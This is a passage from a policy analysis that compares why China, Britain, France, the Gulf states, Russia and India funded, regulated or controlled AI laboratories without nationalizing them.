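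Zhang better explains the national fund's stake in DeepSeek. In The Wire China, she argues that Beijing runs its technology sector much as a large company runs a digital platform, bringing firms in with money and then coordinating them. In her view, the fund, which started with 60 billion yuan, invested so that DeepSeek would develop its models to work well on Chinese chips. This would increase demand for those chips and reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. The timing weakens the argument a little, because DeepSeek was already cooperating before the state became a shareholder. It released V4, a model that runs on Huawei's chips, in April 2026, two months before the investment.

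### Why Beijing stopped short of ownership

Belief in free markets explains very little about why China did not take over its AI laboratories. The Communist Party brought almost all private industry under joint state ownership in 1956, and the constitution still calls the state-owned economy the leading force. Officials value private companies, but for practical reasons. China's State Council credits them with more than 60 percent of economic output and 80 percent of urban jobs. Private investors, including foreign ones, had also helped to pay for the national AI plan of 2017, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). American and Chinese officials might agree that entrepreneurs build better chatbots than ministries do, but only the Americans would be likely to object to state ownership on principle.

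Chinese law was not much of an obstacle either. In April 2025 the legislature passed a law to protect private business, but *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (Horsley, 2025) found little new in it. The law bars officials from imposing unlawful fees and from applying new rules retroactively, and it threatens violators with punishment. But lawmakers dropped a proposal to make governments report regularly on how they treated private firms, and companies rarely sue their regulators because they need to stay on good terms with them.

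The new law also provides no compensation when a general change of policy ruins a business. Horsley's example is private tutoring. In July 2021 the government abruptly ordered online tutoring companies to narrow their business and become nonprofits, wiping out billions of dollars of market value. Even then, the state did not take over the companies. A government that could impose such changes on a whole industry did not need a new power to control a few AI laboratories.

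Money was not a serious barrier either. DeepSeek's November valuation of 615.5 billion yuan is about 2 percent of what governments at all levels in China spend in a year, and in the spring investors were still discussing a valuation of around $10 billion. Private funding was also less plentiful than in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. If governments took over laboratories because private funding fell short, China had more reason to do so than the United States.

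The Cairo Review argues that Beijing held back because it feared that a takeover would drive away researchers and make a laboratory answer to officials instead of customers, which could cause it to fall behind even with privileged access to chips. The article infers this from policy documents that emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes. The inference is plausible, but while the documents show that officials want to keep researchers motivated, they do not mention anyone considering and rejecting a takeover.

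Beijing also took a harsher step to keep its researchers. In 2026 it began requiring some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State companies had long imposed such limits on their senior staff, but extending them to the private sector was unusual. InternetUA reports that by September officials had told some executives that their spouses and children needed permission too.

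These controls both weaken and strengthen the talent argument. They would have made it harder for a researcher who disliked working for the state to move to California, so the government had less to fear from a takeover. But the researcher could still have gone to one of the laboratory's many Chinese rivals the next week. The travel rules may also drive people away sooner, since ambitious young engineers now have a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

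Of the explanations for why the United States did not nationalize a laboratory, control without ownership fits China best, as the Manus case shows. Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. The Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while officials investigated. According to Bloomberg reporting summarized by InternetUA, Meta had to cancel the deal. The US government, by comparison, could not get Anthropic to delete two clauses from a contract.

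No Chinese laboratory has publicly refused its government's demands the way Anthropic did. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese laboratories were deeply involved in military work, so the state may never have asked them for anything they were unwilling to provide. The article says a takeover could follow if a laboratory became indispensable while resisting official guidance, or after a major accident or a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the state would probably tighten licensing and issue direct instructions first, according to the article.

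### DeepMind after its sale to Google

Britain's best chance to control a frontier laboratory came in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London startup with almost no revenue, for a reported £400 million. At the time, ministers could block a merger on national security grounds only under a general competition law, the Enterprise Act 2002. That law mostly covered takeovers of companies with a British turnover above £70 million, or mergers that created or enlarged a market share of at least 25%. The deal almost certainly met neither condition, and few people in government would then have seen a company known for teaching computers to play video games as a national security concern.

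Parliament later closed this gap. Since January 2022 the National Security and Investment Act has required buyers to tell the government before they acquire more than a quarter of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can attach conditions to a deal, block it or reverse it. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport, Wales. An American company bought it, so the state did not become the owner.

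The Act does not let ministers take DeepMind from Alphabet, Google's parent company. It covers changes of ownership, not existing owners, and reaches back only to deals completed since November 12, 2020. If Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind, ministers could block the sale.

Britain had stronger measures available, so a lack of legal power cannot explain why it left DeepMind alone. Parliament can nationalize a company by statute, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition property in an emergency without compensation, although Parliament has to approve the regulations within a week and they expire after 30 days.

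A takeover would have gained Britain little, though. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California. The combined laboratory trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips, in data centers that are mostly outside Britain. Seizing the London offices would have given the government a building, some computers and the employment contracts of staff who could resign. Google would still have had the model weights, the training hardware and half of the research staff.

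DeepMind might not have survived as an independent British company. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave more than £1 billion of its debts that year. If ministers had blocked its sale in 2014, they would have had to find another investor willing to bear such losses or cover them with public money.

The British government settled for access to frontier models. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and leading laboratories voluntarily let the institute test their models. In 2025 the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of these gave it a veto over a release, but it got much the same early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, American companies it had no hope of owning, as from Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London.

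### Public money in France and the European Union

France is a fairer test than Britain because its leading developer, Mistral, was French. Three researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023. The French government could have afforded to take it over, and French law allowed it.

The French state instead bought a stake in Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which invested in the company's first year and again in later rounds. The exact size of the stake is not public, but it is certainly small. In the September 2025 round, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent. All the other investors, including Bpifrance, together put in about €400 million for a little over 3 percent.

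The government also had other ways to protect its interests. French rules on foreign investment cover AI, so ministers can block a non-European buyer from taking control of Mistral. Britain lacked this power when Google bought DeepMind. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Officials wanted a supplier that Washington could not cut off, and a contract with a friendly French company gave them one.

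If France had bought the rest of Mistral, the company might have lost much of its funding. Mistral needed large sums for chips, and much of its money came from foreign investors, including Nvidia and American venture capital firms, who would have been unlikely to keep investing in a state-owned company. France could have replaced them with public money, but taxpayers would then have been paying for a laboratory whose models trailed the best American and Chinese ones. The French case therefore fits the argument that private money made state ownership unnecessary, but only for a company that was not at the frontier.

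The European Union could not have nationalized Mistral, because the EU treaties let each country decide who owns its companies. The Union's role is to provide money and computing power. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories," public supercomputing centers where startups and researchers can train models. It also planned to commit €20 billion to up to five larger "gigafactories," with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That sum is large by European standards, but it equals about 3 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026.

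### Developers that belonged to the state from the start

Abu Dhabi's government founded the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020. In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, and ranked it just behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which was six months old. No other state-founded developer in the Gulf came as close to the frontier. The institute then turned to smaller models that cost less to run. The largest in its main 2025 series had 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Falcon 180B.

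Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, and the company took over ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that a government data agency had developed. ALLaM is useful to Arabic speakers but never rivaled the leading American models. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI suggests that the Saudi government saw buying into an American laboratory as a quicker way to the frontier than building one.

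None of this was nationalization, because the state had no private owner to displace. These cases show that governments can own AI developers without an emergency or legal fight if they start early and accept the cost. They also suggest that state ownership and wealth are not enough to reach the frontier, although a small number of researchers and American limits on chip exports also held the Gulf states back.

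Russia's government was seizing companies at the time. In July 2023 it took temporary control of the Russian businesses of Danone, the French food company, and Carlsberg, the Danish brewer. Russia was at war, its courts posed no real obstacle, and its leaders had no attachment to free markets. Two companies, Sberbank and Yandex, led Russian AI. The state already controlled Sberbank, a bank that had launched the chatbot GigaChat in April 2023, through a stake of 50% plus one share. Yandex, an internet company, was private.

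The Russian government did not take over Yandex when the company's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in July 2024. A group of Russian managers and investors bought it for about $5.4 billion, which reflected the steep discount that the Kremlin demanded from owners in countries it considered unfriendly. The state already had influence over the company, as Sberbank had held a golden share in it from 2009 to 2019, and the buyers needed official approval. Russia was at war, faced few legal limits and had recently seized other companies, yet it left its main private AI developer in private hands. Yandex was well behind the frontier, partly because of sanctions on chips, so it is weaker evidence than a frontier laboratory would have been.

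### India's offer to Sarvam

India had neither a frontier laboratory nor a large state-owned developer. Its government decided to pay for computing power and let private companies build the models. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, to create a national language model and gave it six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. This support was generous for an Indian startup but far too small to produce a frontier model. xAI's first big computer in Memphis had about 100,000 of the same chips in 2024.

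Reports in 2026 that the government might take a small stake in Sarvam in return for public computing power raised the same question as the Intel deal in the United States, which was whether the public should own part of a company it supports. Kalash considers the principle that the public can claim part of the value it helps create more significant than the size of the stake. Sarvam would also be in a better position than Intel if the two sides agreed on shares before the support arrived, because Intel had already been promised its grants without having to give up shares.

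Kalash also warns that such bargains may make a government slower to investigate a company it partly owns or to enforce competition law against it. Kalash would therefore put any shares in a separate public fund, limit or suspend their voting rights, and keep them away from the ministry that regulates the company or buys its products. India's technology ministry runs the program that supports Sarvam and also writes the country's AI rules, so it would face this conflict if it held a stake in Sarvam.

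Most other governments never faced even this choice. Canada and South Korea supported private developers with public money or computing power, and many countries had no developer that could train a large model. Their governments could regulate ChatGPT, buy it or ban it, as Italy did for about a month in 2023, but they could not nationalize a company whose offices, chips and model weights were in the United States.
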